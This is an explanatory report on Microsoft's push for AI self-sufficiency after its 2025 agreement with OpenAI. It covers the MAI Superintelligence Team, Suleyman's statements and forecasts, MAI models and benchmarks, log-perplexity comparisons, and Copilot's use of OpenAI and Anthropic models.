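In June 2026 Suleyman wrote that Microsoft trains its reasoning models from scratch and that "We don't distill from other labs", VentureBeat reported. He presented this mainly as a selling point for customers who care where a model's training data came from, but it also helps keep the thresholds from applying to those models. Nadella has said that Microsoft does use distillation, and the thresholds would apply to any model it distilled from an OpenAI model as part of an attempt at AGI.

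In *Microsoft's AI Chief Insists He's Not Posting Thirst Traps on Main*, Dellinger (2026) thinks Microsoft is certainly taking a lot of institutional knowledge from the partnership, whether or not it distils OpenAI's models. That seems likely. General experience, such as knowing how to keep a huge cluster of chips running, is not normally anyone's property, so Microsoft can use it freely.

If the thresholds lapsed with the April 2026 amendment, Microsoft gained more freedom to build on OpenAI's models. Its right to train a model from scratch is the same either way, so its self-sufficiency plan does not depend on whether the thresholds lapsed.

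### The MAI Superintelligence Team

On 6 November 2025, nine days after the agreement, Suleyman announced the MAI (Microsoft AI) Superintelligence Team, which he would lead, with Karén Simonyan as chief scientist. Goldman and Kahn report that the team included researchers Microsoft had hired from Google, DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Suleyman told Axios that he was looking for more people with "fundamental research capabilities" (*Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push*, 2025).

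Suleyman defined superintelligence for Bloomberg as an AI system that can learn any new task and do every task better than all humans combined. He said Microsoft wanted a "humanist" version that would stay on people's side, and that it would stop developing a system that might "run away from us". Goldman and Kahn called the term, which several companies had recently adopted, better marketing than science for the time being. The team's goal went beyond AGI, which Microsoft's contract would not have let it pursue independently a month earlier.

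Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft now had "a best-of-both environment", in which it could pursue its own superintelligence while still working closely with OpenAI. He would not say how many chips the team had. He told Axios that frontier models were a year or two away, but told Goldman and Kahn that Microsoft would need several years to be fully on that path. The two estimates are compatible if he expected Microsoft to build a first frontier model well before it could keep producing them.

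He was also unwilling to match the pay packages of $100 million or more that Meta had reportedly offered some researchers. He told Bloomberg that he preferred to add people gradually and build a team rather than collect individuals.

By August 2026 Ali Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence team. *Microsoft 2.5* (Foley, 2026) reports that he too described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission.

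### Did the agreement change Microsoft's course?

Press coverage in November 2025 tended to present the new team as a result of the October agreement. For example, PYMNTS wrote in *Microsoft AI Chief Outlines OpenAI-Less Roadmap* that the deal allowed Microsoft to establish the team. Suleyman encouraged this view in June 2026, when he told VentureBeat that Microsoft was "set free from our contract with OpenAI about six months ago". The agreement was then just over seven months old, so he was almost certainly referring to it.

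Microsoft decided to become self-sufficient before the October 2025 agreement gave it permission. In November 2025, Suleyman told Goldman and Kahn that the self-sufficiency effort had been going for about a year. On Decoder in June 2026, he said that Microsoft "made the decision in the early part of last year" (2025) and that the decision had informed the contract negotiations. By these accounts, the effort began between late 2024 and early 2025.

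If he is correct, Microsoft negotiated for the right to build its own frontier models because it already wanted to build them, and the popular account has cause and effect partly backwards.

Suleyman has an interest in making the change look planned, and he is vague about how it began. He told Bloomberg that developing Microsoft's own AI was "a big part" of why he joined in 2024. But when asked on Decoder whether this had been the plan when Microsoft hired him, he said only that it had been the plan for the previous 18 months. He also said that OpenAI's boardroom crisis had triggered the change, and a few minutes later that the change had been under way long before the crisis.

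Some evidence does not depend on his memory. The Decoder, citing The Information, reports that Suleyman ran into trouble when he tried to replicate OpenAI's models, and complained to Mira Murati, then OpenAI's technology chief, that OpenAI was not sharing what it owed. Murati left OpenAI in September 2024, so this work must have begun within about six months of his arrival at Microsoft. Replicating OpenAI's models is far short of surpassing them, but it is a sensible first step for a company that wants to manage without OpenAI.

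According to the same article, Microsoft wanted the talks to end the AGI clause and give it rights to OpenAI's IP beyond 2030. The article mentions that Microsoft was barred from building AGI, but doesn't list the right to build it among Microsoft's aims. This casts some doubt on the account that Microsoft negotiated mainly for the freedom to build its own models. Microsoft may have asked for that right privately, or it may have cared more at that stage about keeping OpenAI's models than about replacing them.

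The agreement changed the scale of the work. Earlier in 2025, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI may have just handed Microsoft the keys to the AI kingdom*, Suleyman described a strategy of staying a close second to the leading labs, which was reasonable for a company with a cap on its training runs. He said on Decoder that he had been assembling the Superintelligence team and building clusters large enough to train frontier models only since October. Without the agreement, Microsoft could have kept hiring researchers and training smaller models, but it could not have used those clusters for an independent attempt at AGI.

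Microsoft's idea of self-sufficiency predated the agreement, but the agreement removed a legal obstacle that would probably have delayed the plan until 2031. It also made the plan much less urgent, because Microsoft could keep using OpenAI's models while it built its own. In June 2026 Suleyman told VentureBeat there was "no immediate urgent need to fill a gap", and on Decoder he said OpenAI's models were still "powering the majority of what we do".

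## What Suleyman told the Financial Times in February 2026

Three months after announcing the Superintelligence Team, Suleyman told the Financial Times about Microsoft's plans for its own models. The article appeared on Wednesday 11 February 2026, and a 21-minute video of Suleyman talking to the newspaper's editor, Roula Khalaf, was out by the next day. He had already made most of his points in November, and the terms in force that month gave Microsoft little reason to leave OpenAI, but some journalists reported that it was leaving.

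### His words and the newspaper's

The article is behind a paywall, so many people know it only through other outlets, which did not always separate Suleyman's words from the reporter's. OODA Loop's *Mustafa Suleyman plots AI ‘self-sufficiency’ as Microsoft loosens OpenAI ties* reprints what appear to be its opening lines. They contain only two quotations, the phrase "true self-sufficiency" and Suleyman's statement that Microsoft had to develop its own foundation models "at the absolute frontier, with gigawatt-scale compute" and some of the world's best training teams. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that a company can adapt for many products.

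The rest of the passage is paraphrase, including the statement that Microsoft was reducing its reliance on OpenAI. The newspaper also wrote that the October restructuring had "prompted" Microsoft to build its most advanced technology independently. Suleyman may have said something similar, but he has said elsewhere that Microsoft chose self-sufficiency months before the October agreement.

Even the best-known phrase varies slightly between reports. Neowin's *Microsoft aims to reduce dependency on OpenAI* quotes it as "true AI self-sufficiency". The difference is harmless, but it is a reason not to rely too heavily on the exact wording of second-hand quotations.

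Stellar Moments' *Mustafa Suleyman on Humanist Superintelligence and Microsoft AI's Self-Sufficiency Mission* (2026) gives a fuller account of the video. It is a summary rather than a transcript, and it misspells the name of Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, so its quotations also need some caution. It describes Microsoft's renegotiated relationship with OpenAI, including the licence through 2032, but doesn't quote Suleyman on it. It quotes him as saying, "My personal mission at Microsoft is to build superintelligence." He wanted Microsoft to handle the whole process itself, from collecting and sorting data to training. He also praised Anthropic's success in selling coding tools to businesses. When Khalaf pressed him on his own timeline, he said Microsoft's model would arrive "sometime this year".

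Microsoft already had experimental MAI models, so Suleyman was presumably promising a much more capable one, but he does not seem to have said how capable. In November he had told Axios that frontier models were a year or two away, so 2026 was the early end of his range. Microsoft did announce a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, in June.

### The terms behind his plans

A gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If each AI chip needs two kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a gigawatt can run 500,000 chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take 10,000 chips about ten months and 500,000 chips about six days. In practice, the 500,000 chips would take longer, because chips in very large clusters spend more time waiting for one another.

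The old contract's cap on training compute would have kept Microsoft from using much of that capacity to train its own model.

The table matches the main points of the interview to the terms that applied in February 2026.

| Point in the interview | Term in force |
|---|---|
| Microsoft must build frontier models, and Suleyman's mission is superintelligence | Microsoft may pursue AGI alone or with other companies |
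| Microsoft needs gigawatt-scale compute | No published compute limit, unless Microsoft uses OpenAI's IP to develop AGI |
| Microsoft needs some of the best training teams | None needed, as Microsoft was already hiring researchers |
| Microsoft's own model will arrive in 2026 | None needed for a small model, but a frontier model might have broken the old compute cap |
| Microsoft has a licence through 2032 | Rights to models and products through 2032, exclusive until AGI, and to research through 2030 at the latest |

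In their October announcement, OpenAI and Microsoft also wrote that OpenAI "remains Microsoft's frontier model partner". This does not rule out Suleyman's plan, because the companies listed Microsoft's right to pursue AGI independently in the same announcement and did not write that OpenAI would be its only such partner.

### Was Microsoft leaving OpenAI?

Windows Central's *Microsoft confirms plan to ditch OpenAI* gave the most dramatic interpretation, reporting that Suleyman had "just confirmed" that Microsoft was preparing to drop OpenAI's models. It supported this with his quotation about foundation models at the frontier, in which he did not mention dropping OpenAI's models.

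Frank Shaw, Microsoft's head of communications, responded on X. "We are in a multi-model world," he wrote, adding that OpenAI "has a huge role for us" and that Microsoft was also building frontier models "for specific things we want to do". Windows Central added his comments to its article but kept the headline. Shaw's post was Microsoft's clearest public assurance that week that it would keep working with OpenAI. Suleyman's widely reprinted quotations contain no such assurance, although he had given one in November.

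Shaw also made the plan sound smaller than Suleyman had. A model "for specific things" might transcribe meetings or repair spreadsheets, which doesn't require superintelligence. Part of Shaw's job was to calm OpenAI and investors, so Suleyman's version is probably the better guide to what his team was trying to do, while Shaw's is probably the better guide to what Microsoft's products would use in the meantime.

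The contract supports Shaw on the main point. In February 2026 Microsoft still had its exclusive licence, its stake in OpenAI, its share of OpenAI's revenue and OpenAI's Azure order. No published term obliged Microsoft to use OpenAI's models, so it could have removed them from Copilot. But it would have given up the best models it had rights to, while still depending on OpenAI as an investment and a customer. That would have made sense only once Microsoft had better or much cheaper models.

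Two weeks after the interview, Microsoft and OpenAI said that their terms were unchanged and that the partnership gave both companies "room to pursue new opportunities independently". Suleyman's plan fits that description and does not require the companies to end their partnership.

### A hedge against one supplier

Other outlets were more careful. Quartz wrote that Microsoft wanted out of the "powered by someone else" business, even as it kept its relationship with OpenAI intact. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Microsoft Moves Toward AI Self-Sufficiency Amid Evolving OpenAI Ties* similarly described a reduction in long-term dependence. On this view, Microsoft was hedging by building some of its own AI while continuing to use OpenAI's.

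Microsoft had good reason to hedge because its licence would eventually run out, but until then the contract covered some of the risk of relying on OpenAI. If OpenAI had collapsed in 2027, Microsoft would presumably still have had the weights of the models released by then. It would not have had new ones, and a two-year-old model is hard to sell in a fast-moving market. But Microsoft was also buying new models from Anthropic. In November, Windows Central reported, Suleyman had said of the choice between suppliers, "There's no reason for us to be religious about that." A second supplier costs far less than a gigawatt of chips, so the wish for a backup does not fully explain his plan.

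Suleyman gave a better explanation in June 2026, on The Verge's podcast Decoder. He said that as OpenAI's revenue grew, its leaders "saw opportunities to go full stack". They started building data centres and designing a chip, and they sold ChatGPT Enterprise directly to businesses, Microsoft's main customers. Anthropic sells to businesses too. If Microsoft bought all its models from companies like these, it would depend on competitors however many suppliers it had. Microsoft was therefore probably hedging against renting frontier models from anyone, not just from OpenAI.

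### What was new since November

Very little in the interview was new. In November 2025, according to Windows Central, Suleyman had said that "Microsoft needs to be self-sufficient in AI" and had to train frontier models with its own data and compute. The same month he told Goldman and Kahn that he wanted a team culture "focused on developing the absolute frontier", and PYMNTS covered his plans under a headline about an "OpenAI-less" roadmap. The contract did not change between November and February, so he had no new freedom to announce.

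The interview is therefore best understood as Suleyman restating a hedge. His main additions seem to have been the date for a model and the scale of the computing.

His position had changed much more during 2025. Before the October agreement, he had already called it "absolutely mission-critical" for Microsoft to be self-sufficient in AI in the long term, Windows Central reported. But he had also said that building the world's best model first was "very, very expensive" and would duplicate OpenAI's work unnecessarily. By November, he was using self-sufficiency to mean building frontier models rather than staying a close second to the leading labs.

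Suleyman used nearly the same words at Microsoft's developer conference in June 2026, saying the company had to be "truly self-sufficient in AI", according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI CEO*. By December he had partly returned to his earlier position. *No, you can’t make Claude or ChatGPT ‘suffer’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports him saying that Microsoft was "deliberately" two or perhaps three months behind the absolute frontier because of the cost of being there. This is hard to reconcile with his February statement that Microsoft's models had to be at the absolute frontier. He may have lowered the goal, or he may have been presenting as a choice a gap that Microsoft had not managed to close.

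### Why the interview drew so much attention

Much of the coverage was about jobs. Suleyman predicted human-level performance on "most, if not all, professional tasks", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. He said AI would fully automate most of the work people do at a computer within 12 to 18 months, or between February and August 2027. His examples were lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff.

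Those are separate predictions. He said "most, if not all" about what AI would be able to do, but only "most" about what it would take over. An AI might draft contracts as well as a lawyer long before law firms and their insurers let it work alone. Some reports conflated the two. OODA Loop linked to a story headlined with the prediction that AI would automate "most, if not all" white-collar tasks. The headline of *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months* (Angelo, 2026) left out "most" and referred to "all white-collar work".

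The timing also helped the prediction spread. Angelo notes that software shares had fallen sharply the week before, after Anthropic and OpenAI launched agents that could do many of the jobs of business software. An essay by Matt Shumer comparing the moment to February 2020, just before the pandemic reached America, was also going viral. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft AI CEO Mustafa Suleyman Issues 18-Month Warning for Office Workers* described the 18-month figure as "rattling around office blocks and LinkedIn feeds". The figure was still circulating in May, when a sceptical commentary from UTS (2026), a university in Sydney, compared the renewed coverage to tabloid stories about giant sharks.

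The remarks about OpenAI also mattered to investors because OpenAI accounted for nearly half of Microsoft's backlog. A break between the two companies would have put a large part of Microsoft's expected revenue in doubt.

Suleyman based his forecast on the growth of computing power. According to Stellar Moments, he expected the computation used in training to grow another thousandfold in three years, or tenfold a year. Angelo contrasted this with a study by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, in which software developers took about 20% longer to finish tasks when they used AI. But METR tested tools from early 2025, so the result is weak evidence about what models will do in 2027.

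Suleyman's deadline has not passed, but he has already weakened his forecast. According to Lichtenberg, he told Fortune's conference in December 2026 that models would exceed human performance on "many, if not most" digital knowledge-work tasks, probably in 2027 and certainly by 2028. This forecast is about what models will be able to do, and he does not appear to have repeated his prediction of full automation.

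### What the forecast had to do with the contract

Suleyman's forecast had no contractual force because a Microsoft executive's prediction could not trigger the AGI terms. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products also did not depend on whether he was right.

If he was right, though, Microsoft stood to lose some of its other rights early. Stellar Moments reports that he used the term "professional-grade AGI" for a system that can do most of what an ordinary professional does each day. This definition is fairly close to the 2019 contract's definition of AGI but easier to meet, because it leaves out manual work and requires only that the system match people. OpenAI might still have submitted such a system to the panel.

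If the panel had verified AGI in August 2027 under the February terms, Microsoft's licence would have immediately stopped being exclusive, and Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's research more than three years early. Anyone at Microsoft who believed the forecast therefore had a strong reason to want the company to be training its own frontier models by then. Suleyman does not seem to have made this argument to the Financial Times. The April amendment weakened the argument by leaving Microsoft with less to lose from AGI.

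## What Microsoft built and what it still bought by December 2026

By December 2026 Microsoft had trained a large base model that did about as well on one narrow test as the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Microsoft's own models handled speech, images and some of the routine coding in its products, but those products still relied on models from OpenAI and Anthropic for harder work.

### From MAI-1-preview to MAI-Thinking-1

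Microsoft AI announced MAI-1-preview, an early in-house language model, in August 2025, two months before the new agreement with OpenAI. It trained the model on roughly 15,000 Nvidia H100 chips, according to Semafor's *Microsoft unveils powerful new homegrown AI models*, while xAI had used more than 100,000 for Grok. Suleyman told Semafor that the model was "punching way above its weight" because his team had chosen its training data carefully. The old contract still capped training compute, so the small cluster may not have been entirely Microsoft's choice.

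Speech and image models followed in April 2026. These are much smaller projects than a frontier language model, but Microsoft soon put later versions of them into its products.

On 2 June 2026 Microsoft launched seven models. Suleyman (2026), in *Building a hill-climbing machine*, called the work behind them "a superintelligence lab". The most ambitious was MAI-Thinking-1, a reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. Another, MAI-Code-1-Flash, was a small, cheap model for programmers.

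Microsoft AI (2026) reports that MAI-Thinking-1 scored 97.0% on the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics contest for school students, and 87.7% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The model scored lower on SWE-Bench Pro, which tests the ability to fix real software, solving 52.8% of the tasks according to the reference site labindex.

*Microsoft strikes out on its own*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, notes that the contest score placed MAI-Thinking-1 third in Microsoft's own comparison. The score is so close to 100% that it reveals little about how the model compares with the leaders. The model also scored 94.5% on the 2026 contest, whose questions were newer and so less likely to be in its training data. The two scores differ by less than one question out of 30, which suggests that the model had not simply memorized the answers.

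Labindex reports that Microsoft described MAI-Thinking-1 as competitive with Claude Sonnet 4.6, which belongs to Anthropic's mid-range line, below Opus. By that description, the model fell short of the standard Suleyman set in February, when he told the Financial Times that Microsoft's models had to be at the absolute frontier.

### Trillions of parameters, billions in use

Because MAI-Thinking-1 is a mixture-of-experts model, it uses only 35 billion of its roughly one trillion parameters for each token.

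In an ordinary ("dense") language model, every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a large number of separate small networks, called experts, and a router that chooses among them. MAI-Thinking-1 has 512 experts and uses eight for each token, though the eight may change from one token to the next. For the word "invoice", for example, the router gives each expert a score, sends the word to the eight with the highest scores and adds up their results.

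Eight out of 512 is 1.6%, but 35 billion out of a trillion is 3.5%. The difference comes from the parts of the network that every token passes through, such as those that relate each word to the words before it.

The name "expert" is slightly misleading because nobody assigns each expert a subject, such as accounting or French. The router and the experts learn together during training how to divide the work, and the resulting division is often hard to interpret.

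This design saves a great deal of calculation. Microsoft trained the base model on 30 trillion tokens, according to labindex, so the usual estimate of its training compute is:

6 × 35 billion × 30 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

A dense model with a trillion parameters would have needed nearly thirty times as much computation for the same data. The mixture-of-experts design does not save memory, because the computer has to keep every expert loaded in case the next token needs it.

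MAI-Base-2, which Microsoft announced on 15 October 2026, is larger and uses an even smaller proportion of its parameters for each token: 80 billion of 2.8 trillion, or just under 3%. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes, and Microsoft would need about fifteen of Nvidia's GB200 chips just to store one copy.

MAI-Base-2's 80 billion active parameters are therefore a better guide to the cost of training and running it than the 2.8 trillion total, which overstates that cost. It has a little over twice as many active parameters as its predecessor.

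### What Suleyman told his staff

On the day of the announcement, Suleyman told a staff meeting that MAI-Base-2 was better than the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol, and that Microsoft had trained it with a quarter of the compute OpenAI used, according to a Business Insider story summarized in 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026). He said Microsoft had privately compared its model with several of OpenAI's, including the one behind GPT-5.6, codenamed "Spud". Microsoft declined to comment and OpenAI did not respond.

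A base model is a model that has only been through pre-training, the first and usually longest stage of training, in which it learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. It isn't yet much use to customers. If someone types a question, it might answer, or it might continue with more questions, because lists of questions are common on the internet. Post-training teaches it to follow instructions, reason at length and use tools.

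Labs test base models by measuring how well they predict text they have never seen. At each token, they check how much probability the model gave to the token that came next. If the next token was "boots" and the model gave it a 50% chance, the model scores 0.69, the negative natural logarithm of 0.5. If it gave only a 10% chance, it scores 2.3. The average over the whole text is the log-perplexity, and lower is better.

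Suleyman gave no figures in October, but he did five weeks later because of an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed that labs publish their log-perplexity so that they could agree on shared safety standards, and released OpenAI's own scores. *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Suleyman replied the same day with MAI-Base-2's score on OpenAI's test text, 0.819. He also gave a score for Microsoft's previous base model.

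The last column of the table converts each score into the probability the model typically gave to the correct next token, assuming OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-1 | 0.878 | 42% |
| Microsoft's MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's newest models | Below 0.8 | 45% or more |
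| An OpenAI model that has produced mathematical breakthroughs | About 0.76 | 47% |

The differences look tiny, but they cover most of the history of modern chatbots, from GPT-3.5 to models that do original mathematics.

### Did MAI-Base-2 beat OpenAI's model?

In November Suleyman wrote that the score put MAI-Base-2 "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. This claim was weaker than what he had told his staff. He would presumably have said so if Microsoft's model had clearly won on OpenAI's text, especially since he was writing publicly about a competitor. It is therefore safer to conclude that the two models were about equally good, though Microsoft may have used different text in its private October tests, and its model may have done better on that.

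The comparison is at least technically fair, since Microsoft uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI, according to Suleyman. A model that divides text into longer tokens has to predict more text at each step, so its score looks worse even if it predicts the text equally well overall. To compare labs with different tokenizers, Suleyman suggested measuring the error per byte of text instead.

A more serious problem with using the score to judge a finished product is that a base-model test doesn't measure gains from post-training or from teaching models to reason. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that, on OpenAI's curve, GPT-5.2 was hardly better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. Anyone who used both would have found GPT-5.2 far more capable, and nearly all of that improvement had come from those two sources.

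By the same measure, Microsoft's older MAI-Base-1 had apparently overtaken the base model of GPT-5.2. Yet Microsoft compared MAI-Thinking-1, the reasoning model it made from MAI-Base-1, with Anthropic's mid-range model rather than with the leading models. So MAI-Base-2 could match Spud at prediction and still yield a worse product than GPT-5.6 if Microsoft's post-training is weaker than OpenAI's.

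The blog also notes that OpenAI's test text is fairly small, so very small differences between two scores may mean nothing.

### What the comparison owed to OpenAI

Few others could have made Suleyman's October comparison, because OpenAI's customers cannot normally access the base model underneath GPT-5.6. Microsoft's licence covers the weights, and Suleyman told staff that the comparison drew on technical information Microsoft held about OpenAI's models.

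Suleyman's claim that Microsoft had used a quarter as much compute as OpenAI relied even more on inside knowledge. OpenAI did not publish how much it had used, so nobody outside the two companies can check the figure. For the November score, Microsoft needed OpenAI's permission to use its test text.

Microsoft's training compute is easier to estimate. It trained MAI-Base-2 on 16,000 GB200 chips for 38 days, according to *Microsoft's AI Chief Says It Built a Better Model Than OpenAI's* (Ehsan, 2026). If each chip did between 400 trillion and 1,000 trillion useful operations a second, the run took between 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly three to eight times the estimate for MAI-Base-1. If Suleyman's ratio is right, OpenAI used around 10²⁶ operations for Spud.

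Microsoft also compared its efficiency with that of DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that releases its models' weights. Suleyman told staff that MAI-Base-2 had needed a twelfth of the compute. Ehsan reports that Microsoft publicly announced an advantage of four to twelve times over DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, so Suleyman had given staff the top of the range.

Even a twelvefold gain in efficiency would not be a record. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes how the start-up matched the same DeepSeek model with about a fiftieth of the compute, for roughly $500,000. Magic's training run was far smaller, and its method may not work at a larger scale. Still, its result makes Microsoft's efficiency look plausible, but less unusual than Suleyman made it sound.

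### Training compute in 2026

In April 2026 Suleyman acknowledged that Microsoft could not yet train models at the largest scale. The training run for MAI-Base-2, which began about four months later, still fell far short of the "gigawatt-scale compute" he had called for in February. At two kilowatts per chip, its 16,000 chips would need 32 megawatts, about 3% of a gigawatt.

Microsoft had used almost as many chips for MAI-1-preview a year earlier, but the newer ones are much faster, so the cluster was considerably more powerful. Microsoft has many more chips in its data centres, but most serve customers, including OpenAI, and Azure cannot rent out the chips that Suleyman's team uses for training.

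Microsoft still depended on Nvidia to train its largest model. Its own chip, Maia 200, is designed for inference, which means running finished models. In *Optimizing the frontier performance curve*, Suleyman (2026) wrote that MAI models delivered 40% better performance per watt on Maia 200 because Microsoft had designed the chip and the models together.

Microsoft's use of a quarter of the compute therefore partly reflects skill and partly how much compute it had available. If its methods are four times as efficient as OpenAI's were, the obvious next step is to use them with four times as many chips, which Microsoft has not yet shown it can do.

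### Who runs the work

In March 2026 Microsoft merged the teams behind its consumer and business versions of Copilot and moved Suleyman off the product so he could focus on building models, 凤凰网 reports.

By August, Ali Farhadi was leading the Superintelligence Team under him. Farhadi had previously run the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit research laboratory in Seattle that publishes its models in full, and other researchers from the institute joined him at Microsoft. Foley reports that Farhadi talked about frontier models and also about tuning Microsoft's models for particular industries. A hospital group, for example, might want a model that knows its forms and abbreviations.

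The reorganization left different people in charge of building models and choosing which ones to use. By October Charles Lamanna was running Office and Copilot, and he had built his reputation inside Microsoft partly by arguing for a competitor's models. Suleyman's team could not count on getting its models into Copilot just because it was part of the same company.

### The models inside Microsoft's products

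Microsoft's products used to send almost everything to OpenAI. By October 2026 Copilot had a router of its own, which sends each task from Word, Excel, PowerPoint or Outlook to a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. (This router chooses between whole models, unlike the one inside a mixture of experts.)

The table shows where Microsoft's models were in use. Most of the details come from Suleyman's July post, and those on the November coding models come from *Microsoft MAI Code 2 Review* (Aleinikov, 2026).

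| Product | Microsoft's own models | Models from others |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot in Office | Some tasks, including common ones in Excel | OpenAI and Anthropic for other tasks |
| GitHub Copilot | MAI-Code-1-Flash from June, MAI Code 2 and its Flash version from November | OpenAI and Anthropic, as alternatives |
| Bing Image Creator | MAI-Image-2.5-Flash by default | None by default |
| Dynamics 365 Contact Center, for call centres | MAI-Voice-2-Flash for speech | Not stated |
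| Dragon Copilot, for doctors' notes | MAI-Transcribe-1.5 for transcription in 58 languages | Not stated |
| MDASH, for finding security flaws | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash for up to 90% of tasks | GPT-5.4 for the hardest 10% |

Some of these deployments are large. Suleyman wrote that 170,000 medical providers use Dragon Copilot, which processed 28 million patient visits in one quarter, and that millions of developers had used MAI-Code-1-Flash since June. Developers accepted its suggestions about 10% more often than those of two similar small models, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5.

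Microsoft AI's *Hill-Climbing MAI models for GitHub Copilot and Excel* describes how the company built its Excel model by training a small model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, further by reinforcement learning inside a practice version of Excel. Suleyman wrote that the finished model was comparable to GPT-5.6 on the most common Excel tasks and could run on much older chips. He did not say that it could handle less common tasks, such as finding out why a bank's 40-sheet workbook no longer balances.

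Microsoft's best security result in July came from MDASH, a system that ranked first on the CyberGym security test, beating Anthropic's Mythos by 12 percentage points at half the cost. Microsoft's own model did most of the system's work, but MDASH used OpenAI's GPT-5.4 for the problems that model could not handle.

Wheatley (2026), in *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models*, reported in July that Microsoft was replacing both companies' models with its own to cut costs. It was clearly doing so for some tasks, and Suleyman reported savings on chip costs of up to 84% for images in PowerPoint and up to 89% for speech in call centres. But Copilot still used both suppliers three months later, so "ditching" overstates the change across Microsoft's products as a whole.

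Microsoft has to buy Claude, so when it answers a query with its own model instead, it keeps the margin it would otherwise pay a partner. Ehsan writes that this is true whenever Microsoft uses its own model, but it is mostly wrong when that model replaces one of OpenAI's, which Microsoft has been able to use royalty-free since April 2026. In that case Microsoft saves money by needing fewer chips, and a small enough OpenAI model would save just as much.

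Suleyman also gave resilience as a reason for the change. He wrote that a business has to assume any model it depends on "could disappear" because of a security incident, a disagreement with the supplier or a political decision. He wanted every model in a product to be replaceable. That is a reason for Microsoft to be able to do without OpenAI, and equally a reason never to rely only on MAI.

### What Microsoft buys from Anthropic

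In the summer of 2025, customers complained that Copilot was unreliable and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint. Lamanna proposed paying Anthropic for its models. "At the time, that was heresy," he later told The Information, in an interview that Parekh quotes. Microsoft already had rights to OpenAI's models, so he was asking the company to pay a competitor for something it appeared to own. Nadella agreed, which suggests he thought Claude was clearly better at this work.

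Microsoft's partnership with Anthropic grew in November 2025, three weeks after the agreement with OpenAI. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of computing capacity on Azure, with an option to buy more, up to a gigawatt in total. Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia up to $10 billion. Microsoft would sell Claude models to its cloud customers through Foundry, its marketplace for AI models, and keep using them in its Copilot products.

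The terms of Microsoft's deal with Anthropic resemble those of its early partnership with OpenAI, with Microsoft as investor, cloud provider and customer, but the deal is much smaller. Anthropic's cloud order was about an eighth the size of OpenAI's $250 billion order, and Microsoft's maximum investment was well under half of what it had put into OpenAI.

Microsoft also got fewer rights from Anthropic than from OpenAI. The companies announced no licence to Claude's weights and no commitment to supply new models through a set date. Unlike a GPT model, Claude can't be deeply retrained by Microsoft on its own data. If Anthropic raised its prices, Microsoft would have to pay more or switch models, and if Anthropic withdrew a model, Microsoft would have to switch. The companies did not announce what Microsoft pays for the Claude models in Copilot.

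Buying access to Claude reduced Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI faster than anything Suleyman's team built, because in 2025 Claude was good enough for difficult office work and no MAI model was. But it also gave Microsoft a second outside supplier.

### The Ignite models against the best on the market

On 17 November 2026, at its Ignite conference, Microsoft announced seven more models, including two for coding, one for security and one for images. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) mostly compares them with competitors on cost. The security model, MAI Cyber 2 Flash, beat OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one test at less than 2% of the cost per task. The larger coding model, MAI Code 2, reached 96% of the performance of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 5% of the price, and 98% of the quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

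Those percentages come from Microsoft's own set of coding tests, which it ran with each model inside GitHub Copilot. MAI Code 2 passed 63.2% of the tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 64.1% and Opus 5.5 65.3%. These figures are averages across four tests, which Aleinikov lists, and the results varied widely between tests.

| Test | MAI Code 2 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 84.6% | 78.7% | +5.9 points |
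| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.2% | 69.0% | +4.2 points |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 52.0% | 56.0% | −4.0 points |
| SWE-Atlas | 43.1% | 57.5% | −14.4 points |

MAI Code 2 won on the two tests where both models did well and lost on the two where both struggled. SWE-Atlas, where it was furthest behind, involves complicated work across a whole codebase. Microsoft said it had not yet tuned the model for agents that work alone for long periods, and many of the most valuable coding jobs now need such agents. MAI Code 2 is a reasonable choice for a quick fix to a web form, but a team that wants an agent to move ten years of banking software to a new system would probably do better paying for Opus.

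Microsoft is charging half its list price for MAI Code 2 until 17 May 2027. At the promotional price, the model cost $0.31 per task in Microsoft's tests, against $6.31 for Opus 5.5. At full price it would cost about $0.62, or 10% as much as Opus. If the figure of 40% of GPT-6.1 Sol's cost also rests on the promotional price, MAI Code 2 will cost about 80% as much as Sol from May, for slightly worse results, unless OpenAI changes its own prices first.

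Microsoft had no general-purpose model that could compete with the leading ones. MAI-Base-2 was still in post-training in October, with no release date, and in November Microsoft AI still listed MAI-Thinking-1, from June, as its reasoning model. Microsoft plans to license the weights of MAI-Base-2 to what it calls trusted partners. It would then be a licensor, as OpenAI was when it offered Microsoft its first licence in 2019.

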